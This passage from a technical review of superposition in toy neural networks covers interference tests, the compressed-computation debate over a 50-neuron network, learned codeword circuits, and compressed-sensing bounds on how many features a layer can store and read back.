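Feature 2 falsely appears in the output because W_1 + W_3 equals 0.618 W_2, so turning on features 1 and 3 together produces the same hidden activity as feature 2 alone at value 0.618. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, no decoder can tell these two inputs apart. If they can only be 0 or 1, the 32 possible inputs produce 31 different points in the plane (only "all on" and "all off" coincide), and a more elaborate decoder could separate nearly all of them.

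One-hot outputs don't reveal this, because the output ReLU turns negative totals into zeros. The −1.171 that cancels feature 1 appears in the table as 0. In the standard network, this can be fixed by recording the totals before the bias and the ReLU. These totals are the entries of W^T W, and they add up when several features are on, so n one-hot tests are enough to calculate the output for any input.

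*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls the two problems alternating and simultaneous interference in its appendix. Alternating interference arises when one feature is on and the network must detect that the other is off. Simultaneous interference arises when both are on and the network must detect both, rather than, say, one of them at double strength. Outputs for one-hot inputs measure only alternating interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition, because the benefit of storing a feature and the harm from alternating interference both grow in proportion to how often features are on.

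### How often features coincide

For independent features, the chance that two or more are on is

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

where p = 1 − S is the chance that any one of them is on. A second number is often more informative: when a given feature is on, the chance that at least one other is on too, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). This is the share of the feature's appearances that one-hot tests don't cover.

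| Sparsity S | 5 features: two or more on | 5 features: a given feature has company | 100 features: two or more on | 100 features: a given feature has company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.1% | 34% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 19% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 9.4% |

Inputs with two or more features on can matter even when they are rare, because most inputs to a sparse network have no features on and are easy to get right. For example, the pentagon that is exact at 1 has a perfect one-hot score at every sparsity when features are always either 0 or 1. On randomly drawn inputs, its outputs have an R² of about 0.97 at S = 0.99, 0.87 at S = 0.95 and 0.75 at S = 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.1, the R² is already too low at S = 0.95, where only one input in 44 has two or more features on.

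Even at a sparsity of 0.99, a feature in a set of 100 usually appears with at least one other, and one-hot inputs don't test those cases. A second active feature isn't always harmful, because its direction may be at right angles to the first. But a right angle and a large negative overlap look the same in the table of one-hot outputs.

### When the hidden layer has its own ReLU

The standard network's hidden layer is linear, so the layer's response to a pair of features is the sum of its responses to each feature alone. This doesn't hold in many toy models that compute something rather than reproduce their input, because they have a ReLU on each hidden neuron.

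A hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) has an activation of 1 when only feature 1 is on, and 0 when only feature 2 is on, with each feature set to 1. These activations add up to 1, but the activation is 0 when both features are on. One-hot inputs therefore don't show that feature 2 can switch off the neuron's response to feature 1.

The same neuron shows why positive and negative inputs need separate tests. Its activation is 1 when feature 2 is −1, which can't be predicted from its activation of 0 at +1. In general, a positive one-hot input produces activations through the feature's positive weights, and a negative one through its negative weights with their signs reversed. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suggested treating "positive features" and "negative features" as separate items. If the hidden neurons have no bias, one test of each sign determines the hidden response at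 every input size, because doubling the input doubles every activation.

In a realistic case, the 50-neuron network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, each feature has weights of about 0.34 to its own set of five to seven neurons and about −0.02 to the rest. If two features share a neuron and both are at 1, that neuron's activation is 0.68, the sum of its responses to each feature alone. If one feature is at 1 and the other at −1, the shared neuron's input is 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. The positive feature then loses part of its signal, even though the negative feature produces almost no activation on its own. A test with only positive values would miss this effect and suggest that responses simply add.

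A network can also give correct outputs for one-hot inputs while many positive and negative contributions cancel inside it. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained four networks to compute the absolute values of six features, with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons. They switched on each feature by itself, at 1 and at −1, and added up the hidden neurons' positive and negative contributions to each output separately. With 12 neurons, enough for an exact solution, each input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, each input both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation outweighed inhibition only for each input's own output, so the right outputs still turned on.

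That balance can fail when a second feature is also on. One of the lopsided neurons in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks computes ReLU(2x_1 − x_2/2), with weights of 1/2 to output 1 and 2 to output 2. When only feature 1 is on, at value 1, this neuron adds a false signal of 4 to output 2, which a second neuron suppresses. Suppose the second neuron contributes −6 whenever x_1 = 1. Output 2 is then correctly 0 when only feature 1 is on, and correctly 1 when only feature 2 is on, at −1. With both on at these values, its total is 5 − 6 = −1, so the output is 0 instead of 1.

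For some tasks, one-hot inputs don't test the function the network is supposed to learn. Hamblin and colleagues also trained networks on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR and OR both give 1 when one input is on, so checking which one the network has learned requires an input with both on. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of sparse inputs. Each target is 1 only when both members of a pair are on, so every target is zero on a one-hot input, and a network that always outputs zero would match them all.

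### Choosing the test inputs

A sensible sequence of tests goes from inputs that are easy to interpret to inputs that resemble the data:

1. Test the all-zero input, then each feature alone at several sizes across the training range, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If features can be negative, repeat this with negative values. Record the totals before the output ReLU as well as the outputs.
2. Test pairs, with equal and unequal values. In the pentagon that is exact at 1, feature 1 at 1 and feature 3 at 0.3 come out as 0.65 and 0, with a false 0.13 for feature 2.
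3. Test as many features at once as the data typically contain.
4. Draw inputs from the training distribution and compute R² for each feature.

The number of feature pairs grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 features (19,800 with every combination of signs) to about 50 million for 10,000. For large networks, it makes sense to test the pairs with the largest positive and negative overlaps, along with a random sample of the rest.

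Testing pairs of features isn't always enough. When all three of the features at 120 degrees are on at the same value, their directions cancel and the hidden activity is zero. Shi and colleagues note that the error can then grow without limit, because raising the shared value leaves the hidden activity at zero.

The last step also shows which of the earlier errors matter. If features are mutually exclusive, failures on pairs don't matter because those pairs never occur. If features tend to occur together, leakage in the one-hot table may even be useful. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, for example, the leakage from "December" to "Christmas" is useful, and when a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

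## Comparing the network's outputs with the target function

When a toy network is trained to compute a function of its features, the experimenter chooses that target function as well as the features. Output matching means drawing inputs from the training distribution, calculating the correct output for each one, and measuring how far the network's output is from it.

An average of these differences can hide how well the network handles each feature. Suppose a network has 50 neurons and 100 features to handle, and its average squared error is half that of a network that always outputs zero. It may handle all 100 features roughly, or 50 of them perfectly and the rest not at all. To tell which, researchers calculate the error for each feature separately. They also compare the network with baselines, which are simple solutions whose errors they can work out in advance. The most common is the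 naive baseline, which handles as many features perfectly as the neurons allow and ignores the rest. A network with a lower error than this baseline must be using a different solution, though not necessarily superposition.

### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Reproducing the input is a poor task for this, even with a ReLU on every hidden neuron, because the network can avoid using the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that such a network makes its hidden biases positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where they behave linearly. They therefore trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature:

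h = ReLU(W_in x)

y = ReLU(W_out h + b)

Active features take values between −1 and 1, and the target for feature i is |x_i|. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution.

The main experiment used n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were on at least 30% of the time, each neuron was used for a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons mixed features, and at 3%, a small number of neurons each carried many unimportant ones. At 0.1%, all the neurons mixed features heavily. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so someone looking only at their strongest activations would think they respond to only one feature.

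These observations come from the weights. The average loss would be a poor guide because the first 20 features account for 98.8% of the total importance. A network that computes those 20 perfectly and outputs zero for the other 80 has only 1.2% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Computing more features can remove at most that remaining 1.2%, so the benefit is clear only in the errors of individual features.

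### Which errors to count

A network can err on a feature by outputting the wrong value when the feature is on, or a nonzero value when it is off. Ignoring the second kind of error makes the task much easier. For example, suppose a network stores 100 features in a single hidden dimension, with every weight equal to 1 and no bias. If feature 7 is on at 0.6, the hidden activity is 0.6 and so are all 100 outputs. A loss that counts only active features is zero for this network whenever exactly one feature is on, even though the outputs don't show which one.

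Counting every output equally favours a network that always outputs zero, which is why R² divides by the variance. Another option is to give errors on active features more weight, but then the choice of weights partly determines which solution scores best.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The longest dispute about output matching concerns a network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network had 50 hidden ReLU neurons and was trained on 100 features. Each feature was active 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, and its target output was x_i + ReLU(x_i).

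The network represented each feature with a fixed random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and wrote back to it. A residual connection carried the input around the neurons unchanged, and the network added the neurons' output to it. The network then read out each feature along that feature's vector. The residual connection seemed to supply the x_i term in the target, leaving the neurons to compute 100 ReLUs.

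One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the naive baseline computes 50 of the 100 features and ignores the rest. When an ignored feature is on, its average squared error is 1/6, because ReLU(x_i) is zero for negative values and its square averages 1/3 for positive ones. Averaged over all 100 features and divided by the probability that a feature is on, the baseline's error is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

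The trained network had a lower average loss than the naive solution. When only one feature was active, with a value of 1, the network's output was about 1.6 instead of 2, and this response was almost the same for every feature. Both results seemed to rule out the naive solution.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition. What the network is doing matters because it is used to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Braun and colleagues built it to test one such method, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used it to test another in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Before that second test, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey thought the output weights might contain either one mechanism per feature or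 a single shared one.

### The residual connection changed the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Let E be the table whose columns are the 100 random directions. Reading the features back out gives E^T E x, which is not quite x, because the directions overlap slightly. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

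ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − E^T E

and I is the identity matrix. M has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed, typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. It mixes a little of every other feature into each feature's target.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network, without the embedding or the residual connection, directly on this target. It reproduced the earlier results. They then varied M:

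- With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs.
- With M random, the advantage returned, and with M random and symmetric it almost exactly matched the original.
- As the typical entry σ grew from zero, the loss fell until σ was about 0.03 and then rose again.

Braun and colleagues supposed that the mixing helped the network train but was not the source of the gain. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on the clean target. Its loss went straight back to the naive level.

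It may seem odd that a messier target is easier to fit, but a rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature is on at a time and the neurons output nothing for negative inputs. For positive inputs, they have to reproduce (I + M)x, and 50 neurons can cover only 50 of the 100 output directions. Without M, every direction matters equally and the network misses half of the target. M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can cover the 50 largest and miss less. For a random symmetric M, the lowest error per feature is then about

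(1/6)(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)

This falls from 0.083 at σ = 0 to 0.063 at σ = 0.028, then rises because the network gets the mixing wrong for negative inputs. The calculation ignores the limits that the ReLUs place on the weights, so a trained network may not reach these values, but the minimum is close to the one Bhagat and colleagues found. They also found that the trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that I + M stretches most.

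The weights are only partly explained. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone by approximately factoring it into two tables, one with no negative entries. The resulting network beat the naive baseline for some values of σ, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single training runs, without error bars.

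Bhagat and colleagues also explained why the original solution had seemed insensitive to sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it. When Bhagat and colleagues tested every network at many sparsities, they found two kinds of solution. Networks trained with features active less than about 5% of the time treated all features alike and did worse on dense inputs. Networks trained with features active more than about 20% of the time used one neuron for each of about 50 features and approximated a constant output for the others. This second solution beats the naive baseline on dense inputs without computing any extra functions, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that includes the constant.

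### Penalising large errors more heavily

Removing the mixing term left a clean task but no superposition. In a comment on the June 2025 version of the work, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that squared error might be the wrong loss, and that one that penalises outlier errors more might work better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this by training the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error, with the residual connection removed, the target set to ReLU(x), and each feature active 2% of the time.

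The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 100 per-feature errors divided by their mean, measures how evenly a network handles its features. It is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. Under squared error, the coefficient was 0.999, so the network had learned the naive solution. Under every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046. The results hardly varied across ten random starting points.

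An even error doesn't show that a network handles the features well, since a network that always outputs zero has a coefficient of 0. It is therefore essential to compare the trained network's loss with that of baselines. The naive baseline's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Making the baseline imitate a constant output for the features it ignores reduced this to about 26 times. A true constant, which a network without biases cannot produce, would reduce it to about 18 times.

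### Why the exponent matters

The effect of the exponent follows from the response table for one-hot inputs, where each feature in turn is set to 1 and the rest to 0. This table has rank at most 50 because, as with linear decoders, everything passes through 50 neurons. The squared entries of such a table add up to at least 1/50 of the square of the diagonal's sum. If every feature's own output is a, this minimum is (100a)²/50 = 200a². The diagonal accounts for 100a², so the squares of the false outputs add up to at least 100a², or an average of a² per feature.

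The total squared error per feature is therefore at least

(1 − a)² + a²

which is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The naive baseline also averages 1/2, so squared error gives a tie at best, as it did for linear decoders. Inputs with several active features probably break it in favour of the naive solution, because features with their own neurons don't disturb each other.

If the false outputs are spread evenly over the other 99 features, the total fourth-power error is

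(1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99

This reaches its minimum of about 0.006 at a = 0.82, while the naive baseline still averages 0.5. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, which contribute almost nothing once raised to the fourth power.

The 0.82 is close to the slope of about 0.81 in the trained network's one-hot outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give the same explanation for the shrinkage, that a smaller output for the active feature also reduces the false outputs of all the inactive ones. The trained network's advantage over the naive baseline is smaller than the calculation suggests, presumably because its false outputs are uneven and several features are often on together.

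In a July 2026 post, Linda and Phil reached a similar conclusion about squared error. They trained small linear networks to compress three to five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When only one feature was on at a time, training with squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and some feature directions nearly overlapped. Training with the fourth power of the error consistently spread them apart. They calculated that arranging three features in a triangle gives the same squared error as giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third. They suspected that, for one-hot inputs, every arrangement that uses all the dimensions has the same squared error, and the minimum error of n − m for linear decoders confirms this.

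Squared error produces superposition in the standard network and the absolute-value network, probably because both have a ReLU at the output, which sets negative false outputs to zero so that they don't add to the loss. The 50-neuron network has no output ReLU, so false outputs of either sign add to its loss.

### Has the network computed a hundred functions?

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which studies how linear decoders read overlapping features, accepts that the fourth-power network computes in superposition. However, this result depends on which errors are counted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plotted each feature's squared error only for inputs in which that feature was positive. By this measure, the trained network's error is far below 1/3, the error for a feature the network ignores. But the measure leaves out the false outputs the network produces when the feature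 is off.

With these included, the total squared error for a single feature at 1, at a slope of 0.81, is at least 0.19² + 0.81² = 0.69, which is worse than the naive baseline's 0.5. If features appeared only one at a time, the average R² of the network's outputs would be about 0.3 at most, compared with 0.5 for the naive baseline. The network's own linear output layer therefore does not recover the 100 functions under the earlier definition of superposition, which requires an R² of at least 0.9.

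Each false output is small, typically about 0.08 when the active feature is at 1, and they matter in the total only because there are 99 of them. A later layer with a threshold could remove most of them and keep an output of 0.81. The fourth-power loss is a reasonable stand-in for such a layer because it weights large errors much more heavily than small ones. A layer that added up all the outputs would do better with the naive solution.

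### The learned code

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each feature has large positive weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and slightly negative weights to the rest. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, its codeword neurons activate and the ReLU sets the others to zero. When it is negative, the codeword neurons stay at zero and the others barely respond, so the output is close to the correct value of zero.

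The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the table that comes closest to undoing another table when no exact inverse exists. Treating each table as one long list of numbers, the trained output weights and the scaled pseudoinverse have a cosine similarity of 0.996. The unscaled pseudoinverse would give an average slope of about one half, because 100 features have to pass through 50 neurons. The network scales it up by about 1.6, which raises the average slope to 0.81. Two codewords share few neurons, so the output for each feature depends mainly on the neurons that encode it.

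If this account is right, the choice of neurons should determine which feature the network outputs. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim switched on one feature, took the activations of its codeword neurons and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. They did this for every such pair, and the second feature always had the largest output.

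This code-swap test is stronger evidence than a low loss because it changes the hidden activity and the effect matches the prediction. It rules out the possibility that the network identifies features by the exact pattern of activation strengths. But it checks only which output is largest when one feature is on, which is an easy criterion to meet. It doesn't show how accurately the network reads the value, or what happens when two codewords overlap.

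Another test replaced the trained weights with simplified ones. Given the codewords, the simplest version has three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and the scale of the pseudoinverse.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 56 |
| Naive baseline | 28 |
| Naive baseline with imitated constant | 26 |
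| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| The same, after reducing overlaps between codewords | 1.36 |
| Codewords that use all neurons equally, three numbers | 1.67 |
| The same, after reducing overlaps | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every input weight fitted separately | 1.05 |

Designed codewords work just as well as the ones found in training, so the particular codewords don't seem to matter as long as they overlap little and use the neurons evenly. Three numbers and a rule for choosing codewords therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the trained network and the naive baseline.

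Some of the remaining 12% or 13% is unexplained. The large input weights are not all equal, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the best weights vary almost as much, so something else must also cause the variation.

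The output weights also differ slightly from a pseudoinverse. Replacing them with a pseudoinverse after training raises the loss by 15%. A network trained with a pseudoinverse from the start has a loss only 5% higher than the original network's, so most of the 15% increase arises because the input weights had adapted to the original output weights.

Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions without the residual connection gave the same code. The errors were again even in a network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and an embedding in 500 dimensions, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. They were less even when the original 100 features were embedded in only 50 dimensions, with a coefficient of 0.20. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether these two networks use the same kind of code. It is also unknown whether deeper networks would learn this code.

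### A dense circuit for pairs

Other tasks lead to different solutions. Newgas trained networks to compute ANDs of pairs drawn from 100 features, each either 0 or 1. In the main setting, exactly three features are on at a time, and a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons feeds a linear layer that outputs the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The hidden layer is therefore too small to give each pair its own neuron.

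The choice of loss matters here too. With three features on, both members are on in three pairs, one member is on in 291, and neither is on in 4,656. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three groups count equally in the loss. An error on a pair with both members on therefore counts 1,552 times as much as an error on a pair with neither on. This weighting keeps the network from outputting zero everywhere, but each false output for an inactive pair adds very little to the loss.

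In the learned solution, each neuron has only two different input weights, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order. For any two features, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, their activations are:

| Features on | Both weights 0.1 (A) | Only the first 0.1 (B1) | Only the second 0.1 (B2) | Both −0.25 (C) | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
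|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column exactly equals the AND. The third active feature adds 0.1 or −0.25 to each neuron's total, a disturbance as large as the signal. The output layer reduces this disturbance by averaging over all the neurons in each class, although with these proportions class C has only about 60 of the 1,000 neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of active features and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons.

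Unlike the codewords of five to seven neurons, this circuit uses every neuron for every output, even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own. Newgas argues that at high sparsity it also has less error than the sparse circuits theorists had designed for the task. With ten or more features active, training began to find worse solutions. In one, the output for a pair was about 0.4 when one member was active and 0.8 when both were, which is a sum rather than an AND.

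Different output weights could extract any other function of two features from the same four classes. Random hidden layers also make ANDs readable, so one can learn little about the hidden layer from accurate outputs on this task without also examining the layer's weights.

### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare their code with one that Gibson found in 2026 in a network with a different target. That network's input is a weighted sum of the vectors of a few tokens from a large vocabulary. The network has to give those tokens equal probability, whatever their weights, and all others almost none. It therefore has to identify which features are on, but not their values.

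According to Gibson, the network works like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set. Each token has its own small set of positions, like a codeword. The hidden layer brings every position in the union of the active tokens' sets to roughly the same level, and the output for a token depends on how many of its positions are in that union. All of an active token's positions are in the union, so the network doesn't miss it. An inactive token causes a false positive if the active tokens happen to cover all of its positions.

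The trained network made the errors this account predicts. On most inputs, it divided nearly all the probability almost equally among the right tokens. On a few, it gave a similar share to an extra token whose positions were all covered by those of the active tokens. Tokens with all but one position covered received much less.

The two codes look similar but produce different errors. The ReLU network is slightly wrong on almost every input, while Gibson's network is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. Averaging over inputs hides this difference, just as averaging over features hides the naive solution. In both cases, nobody has fully explained why the large weights vary or why the trained networks do better than the designed versions.

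## Proofs about how many features can be read back

A proof can cover all possible weights, not just those of one trained network, so it can establish that no arrangement of feature directions would do better. How many features a proof allows depends on which decoder is used and whether the decoder must succeed on every input or only on average.

### Two features in one dimension

The opposite pair h = x_1 − x_2, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, shows how much the decoder matters.

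A ReLU decoder errs only when both features are on, so its average squared error on each is p². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives the R² quoted earlier:

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This approaches 1 as the features become rarer, and it is at least 0.9 whenever p is at most 1/11.

The best linear estimate of x_1 is p + h/2. This gives p + 1/2 instead of 1 when only feature 1 is on, and p − 1/2 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is on. For small p, the estimate is off by about 1/2 in both cases. As before, a linear decoder's R² stays at 1/2 as sparsity increases.

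No decoder can do much better than the ReLU when p is small. If h is 0, the features are either both off or both on, and the best any decoder can do is to output the average of x_1 over those two cases. That gives an R² of

1 − p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)

which at p = 0.05 agrees with the ReLU decoder's R² to three decimal places. At p = 0.5 it is exactly 1/2, so a linear decoder is then as good as any.

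Shi and colleagues define packing degree as the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover. At p = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the opposite pair with the same weights has a packing degree of 2 for ReLU decoders and 0 for linear ones.

### Inputs that no decoder can tell apart

When three on-off features have directions 120 degrees apart, turning them all on gives the same hidden activity as turning them all off, so no decoder can distinguish these two inputs. The other six combinations each give a different hidden activity.

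A collision can make perfect recovery impossible while barely changing the average score. If each of the three features is on with probability 0.05, all three are on in only one input out of 8,000, and the best decoder has an R² of 0.997.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, explain when two different inputs produce the same hidden activity. If a weighted sum of feature directions is zero, moving part of the sum to the other side of the equation gives two such inputs. For the three directions at 120 degrees, W_1 + W_2 = −W_3. If features can be negative, switching on features 1 and 2 at value 1 therefore gives the same hidden activity as switching on feature 3 at −1. For all inputs with up to k active features to have different hidden activity, no weighted sum of up to 2k directions with nonzero weights can equal zero.

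With perfect precision, 2k dimensions are enough to recover any input with at most k active features, because 2k random directions in 2k dimensions are linearly independent with probability one. But some different inputs would produce nearly the same hidden vector h, so a tiny error in h could make the decoder choose the wrong input. The decoder might also have to try every possible set of active features, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features out of 1,000.

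Candes and Tao therefore use a stronger condition, called restricted isometry. It requires that

(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Wx|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

for every x with at most 2k nonzero entries, where δ is less than 1. In other words, W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Two different inputs with k active features each differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The condition keeps that difference from shrinking to zero, so their hidden activities must differ too.

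### Recovery by sparse optimisation

Basis pursuit is the standard decoder in compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse inputs from few measurements. Given h, basis pursuit finds the input z that has the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ_i |z_i|, among all inputs with Wz = h. Computers can solve this problem efficiently, without trying every set of active features. Candes and Tao proved that basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with at most k active features if W satisfies a stricter form of restricted isometry that involves sets of up to 3k features.

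For example, with three directions at 120 degrees, adding the same number c to all three features leaves the hidden activity unchanged, so the candidate inputs are (x_1 + c, x_2 + c, x_3 + c). Assume that features can't be negative and that basis pursuit is limited to nonnegative candidates. If at most two features are on, at least one value is already zero, so c can't be negative. The candidate with the smallest total therefore has c = 0, and basis pursuit returns the true input. For values of 1 and 0.4, it returns both exactly, while the ReLU network returns 0.8 and 0. If all three features are on at 0.5, however, the smallest total has c = −0.5, and basis pursuit returns zeros.

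For larger networks, the central theorem is that random feature directions in

m = O(k log(n/k))

dimensions are enough for basis pursuit to recover every input with at most k active features out of n. The notation O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) proves the main step, that random matrices of this size satisfy restricted isometry with high probability. For any one set of 2k features, the chance that a random W badly distorts lengths falls exponentially with m. The logarithm of the number of such sets is of order k log(n/k), so with that many dimensions, failure on even one set is unlikely.

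A counting argument shows why much smaller widths can't work at fixed precision. Shi and colleagues point out that m coordinates with limited range and precision can hold only a number of bits proportional to m. Identifying which five features out of a million are on takes 93 bits, so it needs at least 12 coordinates of 8 bits each, whatever the decoder. In general, identifying k features out of n takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits. *Do log factors matter?* (2019) gives a lower bound of the same order for every method that meets a standard error bound in compressed sensing.

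The constants in the theorem can make its guarantee much weaker than what works in practice. With half as many dimensions as features and a very large random matrix, the proof by Candes and Tao covers inputs with at most 0.023% of the features active, or about two in 10,000. In their experiments, recovery worked with up to about 17% active.

### A single linear readout for every input

A neuron in the next layer can't solve an optimisation problem. It can only take a weighted sum of the hidden activity and apply its activation function. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a network needs if each feature has one fixed linear readout. They require

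|v_i·h − x_i| < ε

for every feature i and every input with at most k active features, whose values can be anything from −1 to 1. The feature directions and the readout directions can be chosen freely. For a fixed tolerance ε, they proved that

- m of order k² log n is sufficient
- m of order at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

The necessary width therefore grows almost as fast as the square of k, whereas for basis pursuit a width roughly proportional to k is enough. The lower bound holds when the tolerance is below one half and n is larger than 5k³/ε². For k = 5 and ε = 0.25, that threshold is 10,000 features.

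The proof that k² log n is sufficient uses random directions with entries of ±1/√m and reads each feature along its own direction. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can't cause an error of ε. The probability that two given directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap below ε/k once m is larger than

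(4k²/ε²) ln n

For a million features, five of them active, and a tolerance of 0.5, this is about 5,500 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions, but going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it. This is why a layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at once.

The lower bound is harder to prove because features can overlap strongly without interfering when the readout directions are separate from the feature directions. The proof therefore uses the matrix V^T W, whose entries are the readout values v_i·W_j, instead of the overlaps between feature directions.

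1. With feature i on alone at value 1, its readout must be within ε of 1, so every diagonal entry is close to 1. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value is above ε/k.
2. No row can contain 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and switching on those k features would produce an error above ε.
3. The table has rank at most m. A table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair with a large entry.
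4. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, gives the minimum number of such pairs. Here there must be at least 2kn of them, so some row has at least 2k large entries, which contradicts step 2.

Step 3 relies on a theorem from Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*. If an N-by-N table has 1s on the diagonal and every other entry is at most η in absolute value, with η between 1/√N and 1/2, then its rank is at least of order log N/(η² log(1/η)). Setting η to about ε/k gives the k² and the log k in the lower bound.

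Alon's proof begins with the argument that gives the minimum total squared overlap. For a symmetric table, this argument shows that the rank is at least N/(1 + (N − 1)η²). This bound never exceeds 1/η², however large N becomes. To get a bound that keeps growing, Alon raises every entry to a power. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they stay the same, while the other entries shrink much faster than the rank can grow. For example, with a million rows and η = 0.1, the first bound shows that the rank is at least 100. Cubing the entries and applying the bound again shows that the original rank must be at least 144.

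### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that adding a ReLU to each linear readout barely reduces the required width in their setting, even though a ReLU made a large difference for the opposite pair. They consider features that are either 0 or 1, with at most k of them on at once, where k is below √n. For every such input, the output for each feature must be positive exactly when that feature is on.

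Suppose the outputs σ(v_i·h + b_i) satisfy this requirement, where σ is a non-decreasing activation function such as a ReLU. The output for feature i is then higher whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off. Because σ never decreases, the weighted sum v_i·h must also be higher, so a threshold on v_i·h would separate the two cases just as well.

Threshold readouts have nearly the same limits as linear readouts. If too many other features interfere strongly with feature i, k of them together can push its sum above the threshold when it is off, or keep it below the threshold when it is on. The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k).

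The opposite pair meets this requirement for k = 1. When at most one feature is on, h is 1, 0 or −1, so thresholding h at 1/2 shows whether feature 1 is on, without a ReLU. The best linear decoder's R² is only 1/2 because R² also counts the decoder's errors when feature 2 is on, even though they don't change the yes-or-no answer. For k = 2, the pair fails with any decoder because h is 0 whether both features are on or both are off.

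This argument applies only to decoders that take one weighted sum and then apply an activation function. Garg and colleagues leave open how much better a two-layer decoder could do.

### Every input or most inputs

The lower bound is consistent with the high R² of a ReLU decoder because the bound requires every feature to be right on every input, while R² is an average over inputs. For example, 1,000 features can be stored in 500 dimensions as 500 opposite pairs. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the ReLU decoder has an R² of 0.95 for every feature. Yet on about 71% of inputs, both features in at least one pair are on, and the decoder outputs zero for both. On average, it misses only 2.5 of the 50 active features.

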